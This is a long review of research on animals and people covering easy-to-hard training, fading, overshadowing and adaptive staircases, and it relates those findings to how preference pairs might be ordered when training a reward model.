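With $w = 3$, training on the hard pair gives $D(1) = 0.40$, while training on a wider pair at ±3 gives $D(3) = 0.78$, almost twice as much. Training on the hard pair is inefficient because reward and non-reward spread to nearly the same places and mostly cancel. A pair at ±9 is too far away to help and gives only 0.05. If training spreads only a short way, with $w = 1$, the hard pair gives better results than the pair at ±3, 1.73 compared with 0.27.

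McLaren and Suret (2000), in *Transfer Along a Continuum*, express the same idea through overlapping elements. Each stimulus activates many elements, and each element responds most strongly to one value on the dimension and less to values further away. Two similar greys activate mostly the same elements. The most active elements learn fastest, but they are not the ones that best distinguish the two greys. Two very different greys strongly activate elements towards the ends of the dimension. These elements also respond somewhat differently to the two similar greys, so what they have learned carries over to that harder discrimination.

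The calculation also applies to a linear reward model. If its features overlap as $K$ describes, $D(a)$ is how much one update on a pair at ±$a$ raises the hard pair's predicted margin, for a given learning rate and gradient weight. An update on an easy pair can therefore raise that margin more than an update on the hard pair itself. This advantage lasts only while the easy pair keeps a substantial gradient weight. That weight soon falls, because the easy pair's own predicted margin rises by 1.73 per unit of training. The advantage also requires the model to represent quality along a single graded dimension, an assumption that contradicts lock-in.

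The remaining explanation is that the representations themselves change. McLaren and Suret trace this idea to Eleanor Gibson's work on perceptual learning and use a 1999 model by Lisa Saksida as their example. The model places a layer of competing units between the stimulus and the reward. At first, two similar stimuli activate overlapping patterns in this layer. With repeated exposure, the units specialise and the patterns overlap less. The same happens to the patterns for stimuli that lie between the two, so a harder discrimination on the same dimension becomes easier before the animal has learned anything about reward.

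The explanations lead to different expectations in three situations:

| Explanation | Same dimension, but with the reward reversed | Exposure to the easy stimuli without reward | Hard problem on another dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Errors at first, then fast learning | Little benefit | Slower learning, because the animal attends to the wrong dimension |
| Generalization | Many errors, and slow recovery | No benefit | No benefit, and errors wherever the old cue is present and misleading |
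| Representation | Errors at first, then fast learning | Benefit | No benefit |

### Reversing the reward between the easy and hard problems

Suppose a rat learns that the darker of two very different greys brings food, and then meets two similar greys of which the lighter brings food. Its attention to brightness is still useful, but its associations now favour the wrong grey. Singer, Zentall and Riley ran an experiment of this kind in 1969, and Mackintosh and Little repeated it in 1970. According to Turney's summary in *The easy-to-hard effect* (1976), the rats given the reversed task did badly at first but quickly recovered. Mackintosh and Little took the quick recovery as evidence against generalization, which should have caused a stronger and longer setback.

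In Turney's own experiment, rats chose between two panels of stripes to get water. One group spent six days on an easy problem, horizontal against vertical, and then ten days on a hard one, 30° against 60°. Controls worked on the hard problem for all 16 days. Half of the transferred rats were rewarded for the same relative steepness in both problems (the steeper stripes both times, or the shallower both times). Their accuracy barely dropped on the day of the switch, and they did significantly better than the controls. The other half, for which the rewarded direction was reversed, began by choosing wrongly and remained worse than the controls for all ten days, about 720 trials.

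This result is the closest to lock-in among these experiments, because the rats kept making errors based on a rule they had learned from easy cases, even though every hard trial contradicted it. The controls' six-day head start on the hard problem explains part of the gap, but it can't be the main cause, because the rats whose reward did not reverse overcame the same disadvantage. Each group had only ten rats, and the conflict with the two earlier studies remains unexplained.

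In another experiment, Turney kept the easy problem but changed the hard one so that generalization could not help. The stripes now sloped at 60° to the right or to the left. Both slopes are equally far from horizontal and equally far from vertical, so whatever the rats had learned about those two orientations applied equally to each. If attention to orientation were enough, the easy problem should still have helped, but the 32 transferred rats did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the 16 controls over the last ten days.

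Turney concluded that attention contributed little, but he also suggested that the rats may have learned to pick the steeper or the flatter panel. That rule solves the 30° and 60° problem perfectly, gives the wrong answer every time when the reward is reversed, and cannot distinguish two slopes of equal steepness. On this reading, whether easy training helped or harmed depended on whether this coarse heuristic fit the hard cases. The same would be true of a reward model that learned to prefer longer responses.

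Other comparisons do not settle the matter. Walker tried to separate attention from generalization by changing an irrelevant cue. Some of his rats learned to tell a loud white noise from a quiet one, and others a loud tone from a quiet one, before both groups moved to a harder loudness problem with tones. If the rats had learned to attend to loudness, the change from noise to tone should hardly have mattered, while Walker's version of the generalization account predicted that it would disrupt them. Neither group clearly beat the controls, so there was no transfer to explain. With four rats in a group, however, only a large effect would have shown. *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* also found that transfer varied by species. When a visual task became harder, monkeys and tree shrews always carried over some of what they had learned, but rats showed no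 sign of this in half of the cases.

In *The Easy-to-Hard Effect in Human (Homo sapiens) and Rat (Rattus norvegicus)*, Liu, Mercado and colleagues (2008) trained people and rats to tell similar sounds apart. One group of each species moved gradually from easier sounds to harder ones, while the other practised extensively on very similar sounds. People improved under both schedules, but those who trained progressively were more accurate and generalised more widely, despite significantly less practice on the most similar sounds. Rats improved less overall but also benefited from the progressive schedule. Liu and colleagues report that interacting gradients of reward and non-reward do not predict their results. They favour a hierarchical account, in which the precision a task demands determines which learning mechanisms it engages. On that view, practice with easy sounds has effects that practice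 with hard ones cannot produce, and it may sometimes be essential.

### Exposure to easy stimuli without reward

If easy training works by changing representations, exposure to the easy stimuli alone should be enough. Scahill and Mackintosh tested this in 2004 with flavours. Their rats learned that one of two lemon drinks, salty or sweet, was followed by an injection that made them ill. The drinks contained 0.9% salt or 0.05% saccharin in the easy version, and 0.05% salt or 0.01% saccharin in the hard version. Rats that began with the easy version later did better on the hard one. But when the rats only tasted the drinks in the first stage, without injections, the strong flavours helped no more than the weak ones. McLaren and Suret found that the advantage of easy training depended on feedback in people too.

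Arriola, Alonso and Rodríguez (2014) reported a similar effect with flavours in *The easy-to-hard effect in a voluntary exposure to toxin paradigm with rats*. Rats alternated between a saccharin solution and the same solution with lithium chloride, a mild toxin, added. The salty toxin was easy to detect in weak saccharin, but strong saccharin masked it. Eight rats that started with the weak solution later avoided the toxin in the strong one while drinking more of the safe version than eight rats trained on the strong one throughout, although the difference was significant on only one of six trials. In a second experiment, ordinary salt replaced the toxin during the first stage, so the rats tasted nearly the same flavours without becoming ill, and the advantage disappeared.

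Exposure helps in some settings. Rats that had merely drunk 1% and 10% sucrose solutions later learned to tell 4% from 7% better than rats that had drunk the 4% and 7% solutions. The solutions differed only in sweetness, which is itself rewarding, so the exposure may not have been free of reward. An older result is harder to attribute to reward. In 1956, Gibson and Walk reared rats with metal triangles and circles on the walls of their cages. Of these 18 rats, 15 later learned to tell the shapes apart within 15 days, compared with one of 11 controls.

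With simple sounds, exposure can make a discrimination harder. George and Haddon (2020), in *Pre-exposure along a continuum*, played rats two sounds in alternation and found that the rats were then slower to learn which one brought food. Playing only a sound midway between the two helped. George and Haddon suggest that the rats became familiar with the middle sound's features and noticed them less, and because the other two sounds shared those features, the differences between them stood out more. The slowing is a problem for Saksida's model, in which exposure to two similar stimuli should make their representations more distinct.

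Across these studies, training on easy cases transfers more reliably when the animal receives correct feedback than when it is only exposed to them. Preference training always supplies feedback, so whether exposure alone would suffice doesn't matter to developers. But they need to know which difference between responses a model learns from that feedback, because the animals in the flavour and brightness experiments had only one useful difference to learn.

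### When the easy cue is not the one that matters

Suppose the easy pairs teach a model to use length, while the hard pairs depend on accuracy, a separate dimension. If the attention account carried over, the model would learn the hard pairs more slowly than if it had never seen the easy ones, even when the two responses were equally long. Under the generalization account, it would have trouble only when the length difference favored the wrong response. If representations change, the easy pairs would neither help nor hurt, unless the model had also stopped separating responses that differ in accuracy but not in length.

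Older research on overtraining bears on these predictions. Sweller (1972), in *Effects of Initial Discrimination Training on Subsequent Shift Learning*, reviews dozens of studies in which rats practised a discrimination well beyond mastery and then had to learn something new. In the first study, by Reid in 1953, rats learned to choose between black and white and then had to reverse their choice. The group with 150 extra trials kept to the old choice longer than the others, but learned the new one in fewer trials. Long practice on an easy rule therefore need not make it permanent. Later researchers often failed to repeat the result, especially when the rats had to learn a position instead of a visual cue, and some found that extra practice slowed the reversal.

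Fewer of these studies changed the dimension itself, and their results conflict. Komaki found in 1961 that overtraining sped up the switch to a new dimension, while Mackintosh found in 1962 that it slowed the switch, as the attention account predicts. In both experiments the new dimension was absent during the first task, so the rats could not learn to ignore it. A 1965 experiment by Tighe, Brown and Youngs was closer to preference data, because both dimensions were present from the start and only one was relevant. Their rats already relied strongly on one cue, and extra practice did not change how quickly they switched, which is weak evidence against lasting lock-in.

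A strong cue can prevent an animal from learning about a weaker one presented with it. Pavlov's colleagues trained one dog to expect acid in its mouth after a touch and a cold stimulus applied together, and another to expect food after a tone and three lamps. The cold and the lamps had no effect when tested alone, no matter how often acid or food had followed the combination. Psychologists call this overshadowing, and it resembles gradient starvation in neural networks. Pavlov's dogs easily learned to respond to the neglected stimulus once acid or food followed it on its own. The corresponding remedy for a reward model that relies on length and neglects accuracy would be to train it on pairs of equally long responses that differ in accuracy.

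Herbert Terrace showed in 1963 that an animal can move from one cue to another almost without mistakes. His pigeons had to peck a red key and leave a green one alone. He first presented the unrewarded key briefly and unlit, so that it differed from the red key in brightness and duration as well as colour. He then gradually made it brighter and greener and showed it for longer, until only the colour differed, and the birds hardly ever pecked it. In another experiment, he placed vertical and horizontal lines over the two colours and slowly faded the colours out. The pigeons switched to the lines with almost no errors, but they made many when the change was abrupt.

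This procedure, errorless learning by fading, shows that early reliance on an obvious cue need not prevent learning of a subtler one. But Terrace's obvious cue always matched the correct answer until it disappeared, and the subtler cue was at full strength before then. Sorting preference pairs by margin instead shrinks the difference in quality, which is the cue the model should learn, while differences in length may stay as large as they were. To copy Terrace, a developer would hold the quality gap steady and reduce the difference in length from one stage to the next.

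## Human experiments comparing training orders

Most of the animal experiments, and many of those on people, tested whether easy practice helps, not whether it has to come first. A few experiments on people gave several groups the same stimuli in different orders, and these are the most directly relevant to sorting preference pairs by margin.

### Faces, birdsong and skin lesions

McLaren and Suret tested for transfer along a continuum in 40 Cambridge students. They blended two similar passport photographs into a series of 11 faces that changed from one person to the other in equal steps. In the easy problem, students learned to press one key for face 3 and another for face 9. The hard problem used faces 5 and 7. Half of the students started with 40 easy trials and half with 40 hard ones, and everyone then did 40 hard trials with feedback. On a final test without feedback, the students who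 had started with the easy problem distinguished faces 5 and 7 significantly better, though they had practiced on that pair half as much.

Each student worked on four such series at once and had trouble describing how the faces differed, so it is less likely that the easy faces helped by revealing a feature that students could name and look for. Another 40 students only watched the faces in the first stage, for at least as long as the others had seen them, and then trained on the hard problem. Those who had watched the easy faces did no better than those who had watched the hard ones, and scored slightly lower.

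Church, Mercado and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal dynamics in auditory perceptual learning*, trained participants to tell birdsongs apart by rate and varied the order of training. One group moved from large (easy) differences in rate to small (hard) ones, a second moved from small to large, a third heard the differences in random order, and a fourth heard only small differences. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, report that the easy-to-hard group was the most accurate on the critical hard contrast and the hard-to-easy group the least. The easy-to-hard group also did better than the random and hard-to-easy groups on new contrasts.

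This is the clearest human evidence for sorting, because the three groups with varied practice differed only in order. However, the easy-to-hard listeners heard the smallest differences just before a test on a small difference, while the hard-to-easy listeners had moved on to large ones by then. Recent practice could explain how these groups ranked. It can't explain why the constantly hard group did worse than the easy-to-hard group, since the constantly hard group also finished on small differences and had heard more of them.

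Church and colleagues found the same advantage when people heard the ordered songs during a different task that did not train them directly on the sounds. This conflicts with the result for faces, where easy examples helped only with feedback. The stimuli or the exposure task may explain the difference, but neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations.

In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, trainees learned to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions in photographs, shown in either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order. A photograph counted as easy if it resembled others of its own class and differed from those of the opposite class. Such photographs are closer to preference pairs than grey cards are, because they differ in many uncontrolled ways. Easy-to-hard order had the advantage, according to the title, but both orders reliably improved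 diagnosis. The experiment compared only these two orders, so it could not show whether sorting works better than shuffling.

### Does easy practice only reveal what to attend to?

If the attention account is right, easy examples should barely help someone who already knows which dimension matters. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, tested this in seven experiments with students. "Fading" means exaggerating a difference at first and then reducing it.

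In the first three experiments, the students knew what to judge, such as whether a tone lasted more or less than half a second. One group trained throughout on tones of 470 and 530 milliseconds. The fading group started at 400 and 600, and the gap then narrowed or widened depending on their answers. On a final test with the narrow gap, the fading group scored 67.8% and the other group 66.1%, a difference well within chance. Two experiments on line length gave the same result, one with a gap that depended on the students' answers and one with a gap that shrank on a fixed schedule.

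Training only on the narrow gap did not produce better test results, even though in two of the experiments the average student in the fading group never practised on a gap as narrow as the one in the test. These null results also count against the common argument that hard examples teach more, either because people learn mainly from their mistakes or because examples near the boundary between two categories are the most informative.

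Fading helped a lot once the students had to find the relevant dimension themselves. They sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World" kinds. Only the height of the horns mattered, while eye size, brightness and the presence of a nose varied at random. After 480 demons, the fading group scored 69.0% on the hard test, and the group trained only on hard demons scored 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. When the test used a wider difference in horn height, the scores were 97.8% and 67.1%.

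In the sixth experiment, all participants read a message after six of the twelve training blocks saying that horn height was the key. Both groups improved at once, and on the final test the fading group scored 69.5% against 75.1% for the others. The gap is not significant, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 17 points behind to 5 points ahead for the fading group. That rules out a 20-point advantage like the one in the earlier experiment, but a small advantage is still possible. Wisniewski and colleagues describe the message as coming before training, but it came halfway through. The result therefore shows that people can make up for a lack of easy examples once they are told the rule, but not how much easy examples help people who have known the rule from the start.

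The last experiment, in which the demons' category depended on their colour saturation, is harder to explain by attention. Fading helped again (60.9% against 51.0%), although the fading group's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 57.1% over the four test blocks, which gave no feedback. A follow-up fixed hue and brightness so that only saturation varied. The group trained on hard demons still learned almost nothing, which suggests that irrelevant variation had not caused their difficulty.

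#### How an ideal learner would narrow down the possibilities

Pashler and Mozer connect their results to a 2011 mathematical analysis by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu. In that analysis, the learner assumes that one dimension matters and that some threshold on it separates the categories. The learner rules out every combination of dimension and threshold that contradicts an example, and a dimension seems more plausible the more of its thresholds remain.

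A small calculation shows why distant examples help. Suppose that there are four dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, and that the learner sees one example from each category. On the relevant dimension, the two examples are a distance $g$ apart, and only thresholds between them survive. On each of the three irrelevant dimensions, the examples fall at random, so they are one third apart on average. The relevant dimension's share of the surviving thresholds is then roughly

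$$\frac{g}{g + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{g}{g+1}$$

The share is 9% with a hard pair ($g = 0.1$), down from the learner's initial 25%, and 47% with an easy pair ($g = 0.9$). Later examples should move closer to the boundary, because the learner then needs to locate the threshold. The best schedule therefore goes from easy to hard, and it should progress faster when there are fewer dimensions to rule out.

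The result depends on the irrelevant dimensions being random. Suppose one of them agrees with the category on easy examples, as length often agrees with quality in preference pairs. If its values are also 0.9 apart, the true dimension and the false one each get about 36%, and further easy examples raise both shares towards 50%. Only examples where the two disagree can separate them. Fading can direct a learner to the correct dimension in the demon task because no other feature predicts the category, but it can't when length and accuracy rise together.

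Pashler and Mozer prefer a simpler explanation, in which people estimate how strongly each feature correlates with the category but make errors. Exaggerating a difference doesn't change the exact correlation, so it wouldn't help a learner who calculated perfectly, but it makes the difference easier to detect despite those errors.

#### Benefits that stay with the trained sounds

If the attention account is right, attending to a dimension should help wherever that dimension matters. Wisniewski and colleagues tested this by comparing two training orders within the same listeners, who judged whether a series of rising tones swept upwards quickly or slowly. Some series covered low frequencies (300–600 Hz) and others high ones (3,000–6,000 Hz). For each listener, training in one range started with large differences in speed and moved to small ones, while training in the other used small differences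 throughout. The experimenters mixed the two kinds of trial and told everyone to judge speed.

The 20 listeners in the analysis did better on the final test in the range where training had started with easy sounds, by about half a standard deviation ($d = 0.49$, $p = 0.043$). If the easy sounds had merely directed attention to speed, listeners should have improved equally in both ranges. The result is only just significant, but a second experiment with 18 experienced listeners also found an advantage for the easy start. Its test came a day after training, used a new task (choosing the faster of two sounds), and included shorter sounds than any in training.

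Training in both ranges ended on the same small difference, so recent practice can't explain the advantage. But the constantly hard range never included an easy contrast, so the experiments again test including easy examples instead of sorting them. The attention account could also still be right if people learned to attend to signs of speed that occur in the low sounds but not the high ones. But attention in that sense would be close to the changed representation that rival accounts propose. Earlier work by the same group also suggests a changed representation. The brain's electrical response to slower sounds grew more after progressive training than after constantly hard training, even though listeners were reading and ignoring the sounds during the measurement.

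The null results for tones and lines may not contradict this. In two of the three experiments, the confidence intervals allow an advantage of six to eight points, and telling two sweep speeds apart may require more perceptual learning than judging the length of a line. People can probably improve both by finding the relevant dimension and by representing it more finely. If reward models resemble people here, training on sorted pairs from one kind of task, such as code, could help them make finer distinctions in that task but help less with another, such as essays.

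Adults learning foreign speech sounds are closer to a pretrained model, because they start with habits that conflict with the new task. Native Japanese speakers, for example, have long treated English *r* and *l* as the same sound. McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1999 that such a habit pulls similar sounds towards the familiar category, so practice on natural examples could reinforce the error, while exaggerated examples would avoid it. When this group trained Japanese speakers, practice that adjusted its difficulty worked somewhat better than fixed, difficult practice if learners received feedback. But three days of fixed practice with correct feedback also produced considerable learning, so people could overcome a lifelong habit without starting on easy examples. Pashler and Mozer report that the researchers accepted this result as a challenge to their model.

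### A simple rule that works only on the easy items

In all of these experiments, the approach that worked on the easy items also worked on the hard ones. This was not true of the categories that Spiering and Ashby (2008) used in *Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration*. People sorted patches of stripes that varied in stripe width and tilt. The boundary between the categories was a diagonal line on a plot of width against tilt, so nobody could sort every patch correctly by width or tilt alone. Psychologists call this an information-integration task.

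Patches were harder to classify the closer they were to the diagonal. A rule based on one dimension, such as "narrow stripes are A", classified 100% of the easy patches correctly, 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hard ones. The lock-in hypothesis assumes that length works the same way in preference data, predicting the preferred response more accurately on easy pairs than on hard ones.

Spiering and Ashby trained people in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or random order, then tested them on all the patches. Those who started with the hard patches did much better than the other two groups. In a comparison task whose categories people could learn by explicit reasoning, the three orders worked equally well. These results fit lock-in closely, since order mattered only where the wrong rule worked on the easy items.

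Their explanation came from COVIS, a theory in which two learning systems compete. One tests rules that people can state in words, and the other gradually links whole stimuli to responses. People begin with the verbal system and switch when its rules fail, so easy items delay the switch by making a poor rule look good. In *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration*, other researchers began each session with sounds near the category boundary because of earlier evidence that this helps.

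#### Four failed replications

Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, repeated the information-integration experiment and did not find an advantage for starting with hard items. Their main comparison was in the second block of 150 trials, when a group that had spent the first block on easy items and a group that had spent it on hard ones faced the same items. Spiering and Ashby had found the hard-first group about 14 points ahead at this stage.

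Edmunds and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect like the original one than no effect. By convention, a value above 3 supports the effect, a value below one third supports its absence, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Experiment | People analysed | Stimuli | Items in block 2 | Lead of the easy-first group | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
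| 1 | 37 | Original striped patches | Moderate | 3.5 points | 0.07 |
| 2 | 43 | Lines varying in length and angle | Moderate | 2.5 points | 0.05 |
| 3 | 38 | The same lines, shown for 0.35 seconds | All | 1.3 points | 0.05 |
| 4 | 52 | Original striped patches | Moderate | 0.9 points | 0.09 |

A factor of 0.05 means that the data are 20 times more likely if there is no effect. The easy-first group was slightly ahead in all four comparisons, though never significantly. Its average lead, weighted by precision, was about 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. A hard-first advantage of 14 points is therefore very unlikely in this task, and even one of 2 points fits the data poorly.

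In the first two experiments, people scored about 90% in the second block, compared with about 80% in the original study, so high scores might have hidden a difference between the groups. The third experiment showed each line only briefly, which lowered accuracy to about 80%, and the groups still did not differ.

Edmunds and colleagues think the original result was probably chance, but they suggest that its feedback may also have contributed. A high tone meant "wrong" and a low tone meant "right", the reverse of what most people expect. In their own first experiment, three people in the easy-first group scored below 15%, so they had clearly learned the categories but were pressing the wrong keys. Including them makes the hard-first group look better, as in the original, but the difference is not significant. Spiering and Ashby did not make clear whether they had removed such people. Edmunds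 and colleagues asked for the trial-by-trial data but did not receive a version that the original researchers wanted to endorse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

#### A possible trace of the simple rule

Some people may have stuck with the simple rule even though average accuracy was equal. In three of the four experiments, Edmunds and colleagues asked participants how they had sorted the items. Most described fairly complex rules, such as sorting by tilt with an exception for patches with few stripes. Across these experiments, 14 of 58 people in the easy-first groups described a rule based on one dimension, compared with 5 of 60 in the hard-first groups (counts calculated from the reported proportions).

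The difference comes from the third and fourth experiments, and Edmunds and colleagues did not set out to test it. In the fourth, it also appears in people's responses. During the final block, a one-dimensional rule best described the responses of 19% of the easy-to-hard group and 8% of the hard-to-easy group, or about five people and two people. The second blocks of the first three experiments show no consistent difference of this kind. Easy-first training may therefore leave a minority using the coarse rule, but too few to change the average much.

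There is little other evidence of lasting lock-in in people. In the experiment by Rubruck and colleagues on rules with exceptions, people did best when the exceptions gradually became more common. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people learn better from blocked examples when a short rule defines the categories ($d = 0.47$) and from interleaved ones when no such rule is available ($d = 0.33$). But blocking groups examples by kind, not by difficulty, so the finding is little evidence about ordering by margin.

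The easy-first groups also didn't show the benefit that transfer along a continuum would predict. Edmunds and colleagues suggest this may be because even their most similar stimuli were easy to tell apart, whereas earlier experiments used faces or mammograms that were hard to tell apart. Their stimuli also had two obvious dimensions, neither of which was enough alone, and people may need long practice to stop relying on them. Preference pairs seem to combine the two situations, with subtle differences in quality and obvious ones in length and format.

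### What people practised first and what they practised last

Spiering and Ashby also found that the hard-to-easy group was about 15 points ahead in the fourth and last block, which mixed easy, moderate and hard items. They attributed this lead to the group's difficult start. But that group had also just finished a block of easy items, while the easy-to-hard group had just finished a block of hard ones. Because the groups differed in both their first block and the block just before the mixed one, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

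In their fourth experiment, Edmunds and colleagues ran all four blocks. The hard-to-easy group finished 4.9 points ahead ($p = 0.093$), and the Bayes factor of 0.71 was inconclusive. Edmunds and colleagues argue that the lead, if real, probably came from the recent easy practice, because the first block had made no difference to the second. That would make the result an example of transfer along a continuum, the opposite of what Spiering and Ashby concluded.

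Comparing easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy order on a reward model raises the same problem, and a falling learning rate makes the two ends of training even more unequal. One solution is to vary only the beginning, starting one run with easy pairs and another with hard ones, then training both on the same shuffled mixture. Edmunds and colleagues used this design in their third experiment and found no overall difference between starting easy and starting hard. To keep the total data equal, the experimenter could put the easy or hard pairs that a run didn't start with into the middle of that run, well before the shared ending.

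Sorting also distorts accuracy during training. In 1988, Lee and colleagues gave each participant the items that the previous one had got wrong, followed by the rest, and found that learning sped up from one person to the next. Spiering and Ashby objected that the participants did not take a common test at the end. Suppose that every learner guesses for the first half of training, getting 50% right whether the items are easy or hard, and in the second half gets 90% of easy items and 70% of hard ones right. Someone who sees the hard items first averages 70%, and someone who sees the easy items first averages 60%, although both know the same amount. The same criticism would apply to comparing reward models by their average training accuracy.

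### How widely easy and hard training carry over

A reward model must score responses to prompts it has never seen, so it matters whether practice improves a skill in general or only on the practised material. Ahissar and Hochstein (1997), in *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning*, found that people's improvement after easy visual training carried over to new orientations and new positions in the visual field, while improvement after harder training was more specific to the orientation and position they had practised.

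Their explanation, reverse hierarchy theory, starts from the fact that later stages of the visual system respond to broad patterns across much of the visual field, while earlier stages respond to fine detail in one small area. Learning begins at the later stages, which are sufficient for easy cases. When the task becomes harder, those stages guide learning towards the detailed signals from the earlier stages. On this view, easy examples have to come before hard ones because the later stages must learn from them before they can guide learning in the earlier stages.

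The theory requires very few easy trials, however. Ahissar and Hochstein found that people could learn from difficult trials alone after a single long, clear presentation (the "eureka" effect). If reward models worked the same way, they would need some large-margin pairs early on, but a shuffled dataset would supply those almost immediately, so a developer would gain nothing by saving all the small-margin pairs for later.

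Jeter, Dosher and colleagues challenged the link between training difficulty and generalization in *Task precision at transfer determines specificity of perceptual learning* (2009). They trained people to make either coarse or fine judgements of orientation, then moved them to a new version of the task. Whichever training people had received, their improvement carried over when the new version required coarse judgements but mostly did not when it required fine ones. Easy training may therefore have looked more general because researchers tested it on easier tasks.

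The dispute is unresolved. *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* cites evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the specificity of learning depends on the difficulty of the training task rather than that of the new task. It also cites work suggesting that learning becomes more specific with more training trials. Jeter and colleagues' argument is a reason to test reward models' transfer on small-margin pairs, because a model trained mainly on easy pairs could appear to generalise well if the new prompts also came with easy pairs.

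Training only on easy examples sometimes prepares people poorly for a hard test. Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013), in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, used dot patterns that appeared to form rays (at an angle of 0°), circles (at 90°) or spirals in between. Sixteen people trained for three days, half on an easy contrast (10° against 80°) and half on a hard one (35° against 55°), and everyone took tests on the hard one. Both groups improved, but the group trained on the hard contrast improved significantly more.

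Eight further people trained on the easy contrast for six to eight days, but they stopped improving after about the fifth day and still did worse than people with three days of hard training. People who trained on the hard contrast improved during sessions, while those who trained on the easy one improved only between sessions, possibly because they needed time or sleep to consolidate what they had learned. Five people who trained on an even harder contrast (40° against 50°) also improved during sessions, so this improvement does not depend on practising the exact stimuli used in the test.

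Garcia and colleagues compared two fixed levels of difficulty rather than two training orders, since no group moved from the easy contrast to the hard one. Their result is still compatible with the generalization account of Lawrence's rat experiments, which holds that an easy pair stops helping once it is too far from the hard one. The result is evidence against training only on large margins when the goal is to learn fine distinctions.

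*Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes a similar pattern in hearing. People learned less when the sounds differed so much that nearly all their answers were right. They learned well when the sounds were very hard to tell apart, and even when the sounds were identical. A reward model can't learn from a pair of identical responses, because the difference between their gradients is zero and the pair leaves the model unchanged.

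## Adaptive staircases and training at a chosen success rate

If learners gain less from trials they nearly always get right, a fixed easy-to-hard schedule can waste training by moving on too slowly. Psychologists have long used procedures that adjust each trial's difficulty based on the learner's latest answers. They designed these procedures to measure perception, but a developer could use the same rules to choose which preference pairs a model sees next.

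### How a staircase finds a threshold

People become gradually more accurate at telling two stimuli apart as the difference between them grows. Psychologists call the curve that describes this a psychometric function. Verplanck, Collier and Cotton, in *Non-independence of successive responses in measurements of the visual threshold*, define the function more broadly, as the relation between a stimulus and the probability of a response such as "yes" or "greater". With two options, the curve starts at 50%, the guessing rate, and climbs towards 100%. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with the true quality gap in place of the physical difference. A threshold is the difference at which accuracy reaches a chosen level, such as 75%.

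To find a threshold with the method of constant stimuli, an experimenter presents a fixed set of differences many times each and fits a curve to the answers. Many of those trials give little information about the threshold because they are too easy or too hard. A staircase avoids this by making the next trial harder after correct answers and easier after errors. *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics* (Cornsweet, 1962) illustrates this with the faintest click a person can hear. If the click gets one step quieter each time the person hears it and one step louder each time they miss it, its loudness eventually fluctuates around the level they hear half the time.

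That rule fails when people choose between two options, because guessing is right half the time and the staircase would drift down to differences nobody can detect. Experimenters therefore often require several correct answers in a row before they make the task harder. In this invented example, the difference shrinks by 2 units after two correct answers in a row and grows by 2 after any error ("one-up two-down"):

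| Trial | Difference | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Right | Stays at 8 |
| 2 | 8 | Right | Falls to 6 |
| 3 | 6 | Right | Stays at 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Right | Falls to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Right | Stays at 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Wrong | Rises to 6 |
| 7 | 6 | Right | Stays at 6 |
| 8 | 6 | Right | Falls to 4 |
| 9 | 4 | Wrong | Rises to 6 |

The staircase changes direction at 4, 6 and 4, and averaging such reversals over a longer run estimates the threshold. *Fast visual adaptation to dim light in a cavity-nesting bird* used this rule with birds that chose between a brighter and a darker disc. It made the steps smaller as a session went on and used the reversals from the last 20 choices.

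The rule itself determines the accuracy at which a staircase settles. Suppose that the learner answers correctly with probability $p$ at the current difference, and that the task gets harder after $k$ correct answers in a row. Each stay at that difference ends either in $k$ correct answers, with probability $p^k$, or in an error, with probability $1 - p^k$. If the steps up and down are the same size, the staircase hovers where the two outcomes are equally likely:

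$$p^k = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 2^{-1/k}$$

This gives 70.7% correct for the two-down rule, 79.4% for three-down and 84.1% for four-down. The statistician G. B. Wetherill introduced these rules in 1963, and he and Harry Levitt soon brought them into psychophysics.

Bayesian methods calculate each trial's difficulty instead of changing it by fixed steps. QUEST, published by Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli in 1983, keeps a probability for every possible threshold, updates these after each answer, and sets the next trial at its current estimate. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* used QUEST to hold two monkeys near 75% correct on a contrast task, and added 15% easy trials to keep them motivated. Another Bayesian method picks the trial expected to be most informative. According to *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the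 Stop-Signal Task*, this method tends to choose values on either side of its estimate rather than the estimate.

### Measuring a threshold is not training

A trial can reveal a lot about a learner without teaching the learner much. An experiment by Moskowitz and Kitzes (1966), *A Comparison of Two Psychophysical Methods Using Animals*, is easy to misread on this point. They taught eight rats to press the lever under the brighter of two lights for milk. The brighter light stayed constant while the other varied, giving 12 differences in brightness. The block method presented each difference for 11 trials in a row, while the staircase method chose each difference based on whether the previous answer was right. The block method gave a smaller threshold and a steeper change in accuracy with the difference in brightness.

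Moskowitz and Kitzes were comparing two ways of measuring a threshold, and the same animal can get different thresholds from two procedures without having learned more from either, so their result doesn't show that blocks teach finer discrimination than a staircase does. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* also reports that adaptive tracking gave different thresholds from other methods, as earlier researchers had found in mice. It suggests that attention and other nonsensory factors play a part, since the animals' criterion for responding shifted with the most recent trials. It also cites a finding that rats did worse at judging loudness when the differences grew from small to large than when they shrank, probably because the sounds lost control over the rats' responses.

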